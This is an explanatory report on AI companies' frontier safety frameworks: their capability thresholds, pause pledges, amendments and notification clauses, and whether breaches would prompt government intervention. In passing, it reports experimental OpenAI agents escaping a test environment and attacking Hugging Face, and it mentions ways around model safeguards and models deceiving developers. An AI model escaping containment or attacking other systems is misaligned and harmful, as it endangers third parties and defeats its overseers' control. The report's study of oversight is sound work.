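# Whether breaches of AI companies' safety frameworks would lead governments to intervene

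## What safety frameworks are and what counts as government intervention

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company explains how it will keep its most capable models from causing a catastrophe. Companies write their own frameworks and can change them. Each company lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as skill at making biological weapons or breaking into computer networks, and describes how it will test for them and what precautions it will take if it finds them. Most frameworks also include conditions under which the company will hold back a model or stop developing it.

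Twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They are eight large developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA) and four smaller ones (Cohere, Naver, G42 and Magic). Each company has its own name for its framework. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework.

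The frameworks commit companies to different things. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting a model's release and eight include conditions for halting development. The frameworks of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI include no conditions for halting development, so continuing development would not by itself breach them.

### How a framework works

Companies and their critics have used biological weapons as the standard example from the start. If a company worries that its next model could coach a person with little training through making a pathogen, it runs a capability evaluation, a test of what the model can do. *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2024) describes one kind, in which researchers give some people the model and others only a search engine, then compare how well the two groups do. Such trials are slow, and companies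 also use cheaper tests, such as sets of questions and answers, which resemble the real danger less closely.

The company has decided beforehand how much help with a weapon would be too much, and this level is called the capability threshold. If the model reaches it, the company must have the safeguards it promised for that level in place. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives two for this case. The company must prevent users from getting the model to help with a weapon, by training it to refuse and by monitoring how people use it. The company must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who has them can run the model without any of the company's controls.

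METR also said what a company should do when a safeguard is missing. If it cannot prevent misuse, it should keep the model from all users, including its own staff. If it cannot protect the weights, it should secure them as well as it can and stop building models with that ability until its security is good enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review, uses the common name "if-then commitments" for promises with this structure. A company whose model reaches the threshold therefore breaks its promise only if it goes ahead without the safeguards.

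### Where the frameworks came from

The idea came from the Alignment Research Center, a research group whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR. Anthropic was the first to put it into practice, with a policy that took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published its own general proposal. Anthropic (2023) thanked ARC Evals and its collaborator Paul Christiano for the underlying design. The policy defined a catastrophe as something on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model. It set out a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each higher level required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. Anthropic said it would pause if its ability to build models outpaced its ability to make them safe.

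The ARC Evals proposal was meant to appeal both to people who feared AI and to people who thought those fears premature, because development would stop only if tests revealed something alarming. Its obvious weakness was that careful companies might stop while careless ones carried on. METR accepted that a company might in some circumstances keep going for this reason, but only after pressing hard for regulation, and the company would then have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its work was no longer safe. So the design included governments from the beginning, as the people to warn when the voluntary system failed. METR also wrote that it did not intend such policies as a substitute for regulation, and it revised that passage a month later because readers worried that people would treat the policies as one.

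In announcing the third version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had expected a threshold to work as a public alarm. On reaching it, the company would apply the safeguards and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act as well. In *Responsible Scaling*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, criticized the policy's first version for mentioning communication with governments only in one narrow case, when a bad actor was scaling up dangerously fast. IAPS wanted companies to tell the relevant agencies whenever a risk reached a set level.

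OpenAI followed with its first framework in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Magic in July 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to the British and South Korean governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. The commitments brought safety frameworks closer to being an industry norm. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could bring the risk back below the threshold. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI made this promise by signing, although their own frameworks do not repeat the part about development. The companies were to take advice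 on the thresholds from their home governments "as appropriate", and to share details too sensitive to publish with trusted actors, including those governments.

(The Seoul text speaks of a model "breaching" a threshold, meaning that its risk has passed the line. A breach of a framework is something else, a company's failure to do what it promised.)

The Seoul commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty for breaking them. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed them in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. At the same summit, 27 nations made a weaker commitment, agreeing to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen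 work on severe AI risks*.

Publishing a framework was the easiest of the commitments to keep, but eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not done so by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Two of the eight had published other documents, according to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had published a summary of its existing practices, and Samsung a framework for AI that runs on devices.

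California, New York and the European Union now have rules that require large developers to write such frameworks, so breaking a promise in one has a legal weight that it lacked in 2024. Meanwhile, Anthropic has loosened the original model. The third version of its policy, from February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds a roadmap of safety goals that Anthropic expressly does not treat as hard commitments. Where Anthropic has turned a promise into a recommendation, failing to follow it would no longer be a breach. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

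### What counts as intervention

Intervention means any use of state power over a developer, including both a letter asking for documents and an order to stop training. A government that would readily do the first might never do the second, so it helps to rank the possibilities from mild to severe.

| Step | What it means for the company | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for information | It must answer questions or hand over documents | State attorney general, federal agency, European Commission, legislative committee |
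| Investigation | Officials examine its conduct and may go on to enforcement | State attorney general, federal agency, European Commission |
| Fine | It pays a penalty | European Commission; a court, when an attorney general or agency sues |
| Order to change practices | It must alter how it tests, monitors or markets its models | Court; European Commission; some federal agencies |
| Limit on sale or release | Some or all customers lose access to a model | Federal agency with export or national security powers; European Commission; court |
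| Order to halt development | It must stop building new models | Court, by injunction; legislature, by statute |

A state attorney general, the chief legal officer of a US state, can take the first two steps alone but must persuade a judge to go further. California provides an example of the whole sequence. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). He sued on 16 November, asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he objects to, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).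 OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

Fines work in much the same way. Eight other states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 and asked for civil penalties, but their complaints mostly concern what the company told consumers about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026). The lawsuits show that states will take an AI company to court, but they are much weaker evidence of how states would respond to broken promises to contain catastrophic risk.

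A federal agency with the right power can move much faster. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter demanding that it cut off access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reported that one of the company's newest models was unavailable within hours of the letter's arrival. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. This was a severe intervention by the table's standard. The department lifted the controls eighteen days later, on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice reproduced in Willison (2026).

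Later that June, OpenAI held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 because the US government asked it to, though the government did not order it. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reported that only a small group of vetted partners got access at first, and that OpenAI shared their details with the authorities. A request like this is at the edge of the scale because a company may in principle refuse, but OpenAI had just seen the government shut off a rival's models and had reason to take the request seriously. For the customers who had to wait, the effect was close to that of a formal limit on release.

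On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked for the last step, seeking a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) discusses the request alongside OpenAI's own decision to scrap a new model. A state uses no power when a company shelves its own model, and an attorney general who files a motion is only asking a court to use state power. The two are easy to confuse because either can keep a new model from appearing.

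### The claim and its four premises

The claim under test is that if an AI company broke its safety framework, a government would step in. For that to happen, four things have to be true:

1. A breach occurs.
2. A government learns of it.
3. That government has a power that fits.
4. It chooses to use the power.

The claim fails if any one of its four premises fails, so it is doubtful even if each premise is fairly likely. For illustration, if each premise has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41).

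AI companies have kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, and did worst on protecting model weights, according to research cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). This supports the first premise, but breaches of safety frameworks can be hard to recognise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the twelve published frameworks and found the commitments so vague that it was hard to determine whether companies had kept them. Companies can also be unsure themselves. Anthropic reported that its models had sometimes clearly come near a threshold while its staff remained unsure whether they had passed it. It applied the safeguards as a precaution.

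Much of the evidence that would settle the second premise is held inside the company. The third premise depends on whether the government's powers fit the problem. A subpoena can bring out documents but cannot keep a dangerous model off the market, while an export control can do that but gives officials no information about how the company tested the model. The fourth premise depends on politics, which has changed so quickly that even a six-month-old judgement about political will may be out of date. In February 2026 Anthropic described government action on AI safety as slow and the political climate as hostile to regulation. Four months later the same government had switched off two of Anthropic's models, and Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* described an administration that had begun with a hands-off policy and was now becoming interventionist.

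An intervention also doesn't support the claim unless the breach of a framework made some difference to what officials did, because governments can act against AI companies for other reasons. According to Greenberg Traurig's note, which follows Anthropic's account, the government's concern in June was a possible way around the safeguards on Fable 5, which is different from a finding that Anthropic had broken its own policy. California's suit against OpenAI also rests on general state law. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices.

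Whether a government would intervene is also a separate question from whether it should. The first requires a forecast based on laws, incentives and officials' past actions, while the second requires a judgement about good policy. Much of what researchers and companies have written about frameworks addresses the second question. For example, Bengio's remark that regulation must accompany the Seoul commitments and METR's view that voluntary promises will not be enough are judgements about policy, not predictions of what officials will do. In its February 2026 announcement, Anthropic addressed both questions, calling effective government engagement on AI safety necessary and achievable but reporting that it was not arising on its own as models crossed thresholds.

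## How thresholds and triggers are written

The chance of a breach depends first on how companies word their frameworks, because a company can break only the commitments it has made. A framework has to specify what the company measures, who declares that a model has reached a threshold, and what the company must do then. It also has to specify whether that duty applies to training a model, using it inside the company, or releasing it. This scope matters because a company can use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it.

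### What the companies measure and who decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophe. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist to develop a new weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19. The third threshold concerns AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth concerns AI that can take over research or dramatically speed it up, and for now Anthropic tests for this only in AI research.

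These thresholds describe what a model could bring about in the world, so no single test score can show whether a model has reached one. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations would. It used to name its tests beforehand, but in October 2024 it switched to arguing, case by case, that a model is still far enough from the threshold. Its reason was that fixed tests might miss new risks or signal danger too early. That concern is reasonable, but the change leaves outsiders without a pass mark against which to check the company.

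Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. They need explicit approval from both only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival models would create much of the danger anyway.

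The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level in one of these areas if it could worsen existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical level if it could open new ones. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

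Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.0, September 2025) sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. The company runs early-warning tests that should raise an alert before a model reaches one. Once a model reaches a level, the company must write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must approve it before release. Version 3.0 extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that can greatly speed up AI research.

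Meta instead started from outcomes in its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, which listed catastrophes the company wanted to prevent. If one of them could happen only with a model's help, and Meta could not reduce the risk, it would stop developing the model. If the model would help significantly but not enough to make the catastrophe possible, Meta would not release it.

| Framework | Who decides | Duty before release | Duty inside the company |
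|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Keep up the safeguards planned for that threshold | Report on the riskiest internal models; delay development only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Adequate safeguards at High | Safeguards during development at Critical, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
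| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Internal governance body | Approved safety case | Approved safety case for large-scale use of models that can greatly speed up AI research |
| Meta (February 2025) | Senior managers | No release at High or Critical | Stop development at Critical |

Amazon and xAI promised less. Amazon's framework of February 2025 commits it not to deploy a model above its thresholds without appropriate safeguards. xAI's framework of August 2025 is unusual in setting numerical limits. Its models should answer fewer than one in twenty requests for restricted information, such as help with biological weapons, and should lie less than half the time on a standard honesty test. Outsiders could check these limits far more easily than Anthropic's descriptions. But the limits measure how a model responds to requests, and a model that refuses nearly every dangerous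 request may still have a dangerous ability that a clever user, or someone who stole the model, could bring out.

### OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, phrase by phrase

Under the April 2025 text, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it has tools but no human intervention and can still break into many hardened critical systems in the real world, using working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" that it has found and developed itself. (A zero-day exploit attacks through a flaw unknown to the software's maker.) A model also qualifies if, given only a high-level goal, it can devise a novel attack strategy and carry it out from start to finish against hardened targets. In September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at this level.

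Suppose OpenAI has a model attack copies of ten well-defended systems. The model finds severe, previously unknown flaws in four of them and writes working exploits for each. It gets stuck twice, and an engineer restarts it both times.

Parts of the definition are easy to apply to this case. An exploit either works or doesn't, and a search of public records and a call to the software's maker will usually show whether anyone knew of the flaw.

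The phrase "of all severity levels" is harder to interpret. Security specialists grade flaws from low to critical, so on a literal reading the model must produce exploits at every grade, and exploits for four severe flaws would not be enough. That would be strange, because severe flaws are the ones that matter. OpenAI may have meant only that no flaw is too serious for the model to find and exploit, in which case four would be enough. Both readings are defensible, so a company that wanted to avoid the label could use the literal one to answer its critics.

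The targets are also loosely defined. OpenAI gives no number for "many", so four systems out of ten might or might not qualify. "Hardened" has no fixed standard either. It can describe both a fully updated web browser and a power station's control system, in different senses, so the people who choose the targets largely determine the result. The systems must also be real and critical, but OpenAI can't lawfully attack a working power grid. It has to test on replicas, and someone then has to judge how much success against a replica proves.

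Whether the model met the last condition depends on whether the two restarts count as human intervention. On a strict reading, any human action during the attack counts, so the model did not meet the condition. On a looser reading, restarting a program adds no hacking skill, so the model did the work alone. People also chose the model's targets and built the software it ran through, but a fair test would not count that as help.

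The model has to meet all of these conditions, so doubt about any one is enough to keep it at High. The alternative route is somewhat easier to apply because it leaves out severity and "many" systems, but it requires deciding when an attack strategy is novel. Honest experts could look at the same test and disagree about whether the model is Critical.

When a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security standards adequate for that level. This condition only requires specifying the standards, which is easier than meeting them, although OpenAI separately requires safeguards during development. It is also unclear whether "further development" means work on that one model or on everything that builds on it.

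The wording of a framework may change. Axios reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that OpenAI had decided to rewrite its framework after its agents attacked Hugging Face that July. Anyone who alleges a breach will therefore have to establish which version was in force at the time.

### How common clear stopping conditions are

METR's counts suggest that stopping rules are common in the twelve published frameworks, but the December 2025 study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is more critical of the same twelve. It scores them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover four areas: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them, and governs the whole process.

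The companies' frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, which means that much of what the researchers wanted was missing from every framework. Nearly all the companies failed to set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, to specify the capability thresholds at which they would pause development, or to search systematically for risks not yet identified.

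The finding on pauses is compatible with METR's count of eight frameworks with conditions for halting development, because the two groups measured different things. METR checked whether a framework contained such a condition, while the scoring study graded how well the company had specified it. "We will stop if we cannot make the risk acceptable" counts as a condition but gives an official almost nothing to enforce. The study's percentages depend on the researchers' choice of criteria, and they reflect what companies wrote rather than how they behave, so a careful company with a vague framework could score poorly. But the wording is what matters for predicting breaches, and on this evidence most companies could go on developing a model without clearly contradicting anything they had written.

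### How Anthropic changed its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first policy contained the clearest stopping rule in the industry. The promised pause covered both development and deployment, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI policy research institute GovAI. The promise was still in place in May 2025, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

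Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that promise in February 2026. The company argued that it had been wrong to promise to keep the risk from its own models low whatever other developers did, because society faces the combined risk from all of them. It said that if one careful company paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic called this a collective action problem but acknowledged that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it was loosening its promise in preparation for a problem it expected to face.

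The argument has some force. A lone pause might slow the field by only a few months, and the company that paused would have less say in what came next. But every developer can make the same argument about the others. The change also leaves governments without a clear breach to cite. Anthropic can now train a model without adequate safeguards, explain its reasons in a public report and remain within its policy. Doing so under the old policy would have broken a written commitment.

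Version 3.0 lists Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry in separate columns beside each threshold. For AI that automates research, Anthropic recommends that developers should be able to make a strong case that even hackers backed by a leading state could not steal their models, and that their own chief executives could not bypass their internal rules. Anthropic's own plans include ambitious security research, extensive logging and monitoring of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and goals, and public risk reports with outside review, but not a pause.

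An appendix on competitors still contains some promises to delay. If Anthropic has developed a highly capable model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This applies only for as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, has contained the risk, it must match their overall level of protection and delay until it does.

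The appendix requires no delay in the situation most people worry about, where a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) added that the company would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover. This gives some indication of Anthropic's intentions, but the company could consider a pause, decide against it, and still meet the commitment.

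### What happened when Anthropic reached a threshold

Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on how the threshold is defined. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework set its threshold for automated AI research at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Readers could not tell whether this meant doubling the pace of progress or only the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the pace of progress.

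Doubling the pace of AI progress is quite different from doubling every researcher's output. Suppose that in an ordinary year, better algorithms and more computing power together make training nine times as effective. Two such years would make it 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective, so a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain, not an 18-fold one. Doubling every researcher's output would probably not achieve that, because progress also depends on things that researchers cannot speed up by working faster.

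Anthropic changed the definition again in July, this time raising the threshold. The April wording compared the pace of progress with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. AI could therefore push the company over the threshold even if the pace stayed the same, provided that it would otherwise have slowed sharply. Since July the pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Anthropic explained that it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that AI which only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere doesn't show this. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but Anthropic raised the threshold while it was approaching it.

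Within months the measurements were very close to that line. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the documents Anthropic published that autumn. In its August risk report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which reviewed that part of the report unredacted, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not.

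In a filing to American financial regulators on 10 November 2026, before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows this because the threshold applies when Anthropic comes to "observe or expect" a doubling. A day earlier, the company had written that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

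Counting expectations is useful because the research is already over by the time benchmark results prove that progress has doubled. But forecasts are harder to check than results, and METR listed forecasts for future models among the things that Anthropic's redactions kept it from discussing in public.

Anthropic had already begun some of what the policy calls for at this threshold. It had launched its ambitious security projects by April. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that on 6 October the company had completed another item, an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards, intended to outperform the outside participants in its reward programme. Under the 2026 policy, the announcement mainly called for more monitoring, testing and reporting, though a reader who remembered the 2023 policy might have expected it to stop something.

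Anthropic did slow down voluntarily later that month. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported on 30 November that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days in the essay announcing the step. Anthropic also delayed the main phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay.

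In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described these measures as voluntary first steps that he hoped to formalize over time. He considered a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He preferred legislation that would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Unless Anthropic writes the waiting period into its framework, dropping the period would not be a breach.

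### The ways out

Other companies' frameworks also have clauses about competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must confirm rigorously that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. Outsiders could at least check whether OpenAI had made the announcement. Google DeepMind's framework is less specific. It treats some of its protections as recommendations for the whole industry, since they do little good if only one company adopts them, and says that Google DeepMind's own adoption may depend on what others do.

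Anthropic's policy had an exit of this kind even when it looked strictest. Version 2.2 allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. The change in February 2026 was therefore smaller than it first appears, but still large, because it turned a conditional exception into the ordinary rule.

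The right to amend is broader, because it needs no competitor. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose a change and the board approves it after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect. It need not give any notice, so it could lawfully change a rule in the morning and do in the afternoon what the rule had forbidden. (Lawfully, that is, as far as the policy goes; statutes may say otherwise.)

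Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Many of the changes improved or tidied the policy. In April 2026, for instance, the company gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of its risk reports. Other changes made the policy easier to comply with. In 2024, after finishing a round of tests three days late, the company lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying the shorter one led to rushed work. On 14 May 2025, it removed sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee bent on theft, from the list of attackers that its next level of security had to withstand. It first put that level into effect eight days later.

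Anthropic gave a technical reason for that last change. It argued that only a few employees could steal a model, and that the biological danger came more from large numbers of people getting round a public model's safeguards. That may be right, but under the old wording the company would have been in breach if its defences against its own staff had fallen short, and the amendment removed that possibility. Even if a government relies on a framework, the company can rewrite it just before it begins to matter.

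Finally, companies can avoid being in breach because their own staff decide whether a model has reached a threshold, whether a safeguard is adequate and whether a rival is close behind. In these frameworks, phrases such as "strong argument" and "significant lead" mean only what the staff judge them to mean. To prove a breach, an outsider would often have to show that the company did not believe its own conclusion, or that no reasonable person could have reached it, which is much harder than showing that a company missed a deadline.

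Anthropic has some checks on its own decision-makers. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and the board gets a quarterly update on these reports. About once a year, an outside reviewer examines whether the company has followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. The review is therefore likely to find breaches like a late report or a missing signature, which are the least likely to alarm a government.

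### Promises to notify a government

A government could act much sooner if companies promised to tell it when something went wrong. Few companies have made this promise, and none of the promises below is firm.

The best-known clause on informing governments is Google DeepMind's. In version 3.0 of its framework, the company says it aims to share information with the appropriate authorities if a model has reached a Critical Capability Level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The information may include details of the model, test results and plans for reducing the risk. The clause commits the company to little, because it states only an aim, sets no deadline and names no agency. The company also decides for itself whether the risk is unmitigated, so if it wrongly believes that its safeguards are working, it will see nothing to report.

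Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework committed the company to notify a relevant US government body if a model needed stronger protection than the basic level it then applied to all its models. No safeguard had to fail first, so the government would have heard early, while the company still thought that everything was under control. Version 3.4 contains no such commitment. Anthropic now promises to publish its risk reports and, if its models could help to develop new biological or chemical weapons, to share policy recommendations with policymakers. Separate documents cover its legal reporting duties.

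The trigger in xAI's 2025 framework is an imminent threat of serious harm, including a loss of control over an AI system. If xAI learned of such a threat, it may notify law enforcement, among other steps, but the framework leaves that choice to the company.

All three promises concern dangerous models or dangerous events. None requires a company to tell a government that it has broken its own framework. Under these clauses, a company that trained a model without the safeguards it had promised would not have to tell the authorities if it judged the danger to be small.

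## What counts as a breach and who decides

A company breaches its safety framework when it fails to do something the framework requires. Campaigners and journalists often call almost any bad news about a powerful model a breach, but a government cannot easily punish a company over its framework if the company followed it.

Suppose a company makes two promises in its framework. It will run any model that can break into well-defended networks under monitoring that can stop the model, and it will publish its test results before releasing the model. Five things might then happen, and people often confuse them.

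| Situation | Example | Is it a breach of the framework? |
|---|---|---|
| The model reaches the threshold with safeguards ready | It passes the hacking tests, and the monitoring is already running | No |
| The model reaches the threshold without them | The company uses or releases it with no monitoring | Yes, if the framework requires monitoring at that stage |
| The company misses a procedural duty | The monitoring works, but the test results come out three weeks late | Yes, though usually a minor one |
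| The company weakens the framework before it binds | It deletes the promise of monitoring a week before the model passes the tests | No, if it followed its own rules for amendments |
| The company misstates its compliance | It announces that the monitoring is running when it isn't | The missing monitoring is a breach; the false statement is a separate wrong, and may be illegal |

Whether a missing safeguard is a breach often depends on what the company is doing with the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the High level in cybersecurity needs strong security while OpenAI is developing it and protection against misuse before outsiders get access. Before large-scale use inside the company, it also needs protection against misalignment (acting against its developers' intentions, for instance by deceiving them). Without that last protection, OpenAI could comply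 with the framework while a few researchers test the model, then breach it once the whole company starts using the model.

It is also unclear when the duty starts. A model may have a dangerous ability for weeks before tests reveal it. If the duty starts when the model gains the ability, a company can be in breach without knowing it, but if it starts when the company finds the ability, a slow review delays the duty. OpenAI attaches its duties to models that "reach" a level, which suggests that the duty starts with the ability. But its staff decide whether a model has reached a level, using "holistic judgment" as well as test scores. OpenAI partly addresses this by promising to begin work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before a formal finding.

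A company that follows its own amendment procedure does not breach its safety framework by changing it, but weakening a framework can do more damage than breaching it. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher treats Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause as the most important of the industry's recent failures. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them. The criticism may be fair even if the decision was not a breach.

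Some companies now keep two safety documents, and it may be unclear which one they have to follow. Shortly before SB 53, California's frontier AI law, took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit the law in California and the European Union. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework its foundation, but says the Preparedness Framework includes practices the law doesn't require. A company could therefore breach its fuller document while complying with the one it wrote for regulators.

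### Anthropic's missed details in 2024

Anthropic has admitted to breaches of its own policy. Its *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reports that the company's first compliance review found a few instances where it "fell short of meeting the full letter" of the policy's requirements.

The review found that Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late. It also found that the policy didn't make clear how or where staff should record changes to its placeholder evaluations, provisional tests that Anthropic had since replaced. In some tests, staff might have got slightly better results from a model by using standard techniques, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Weak testing may be the most serious of these lapses, because a company that doesn't bring out a model's full ability may not notice that the model has reached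 a threshold.

Anthropic concluded that all the breaches posed minimal risk. It had used the three extra days to improve the tests, it considered the replacement tests more accurate than the placeholders, and its results still put the models well short of the thresholds. It also concluded that it needed a better process for tracking compliance and more flexible policies. It disclosed the breaches in the same announcement that introduced a new, more flexible version of the policy.

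These were procedural breaches, and Anthropic declared them itself. No government appears to have reacted, which is unsurprising because SB 53 was still more than a year away and nobody had been hurt. Anthropic may well be right that the risk was minimal, but outsiders could judge that only from the company's own summaries of its tests.

### Google's late safety report in 2025

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to everyone on 25 March 2025 without publishing anything about its safety testing. *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background paper by the campaign group PauseAI, gives a timeline of what followed. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told a reporter that there was no model card (a short safety report) because the release was "experimental". On 16 April, the company published a card that did not mention outside testing. On 28 April, it added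 that "third party external testers" had taken part, but did not name them.

Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that critics believed Google had broken promises made to the US government and at an international summit. In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, Nolan (2025) reported that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August accusing Google DeepMind of violating the commitments it made at the Seoul summit.

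PauseAI, which published the letter, relied on two of the Seoul commitments. Commitment I requires companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Google said it had tested the model internally before release, and the commitment sets no deadline for publishing the results, so a late report does not clearly breach it. PauseAI accused Google only of violating the commitment's "spirit".

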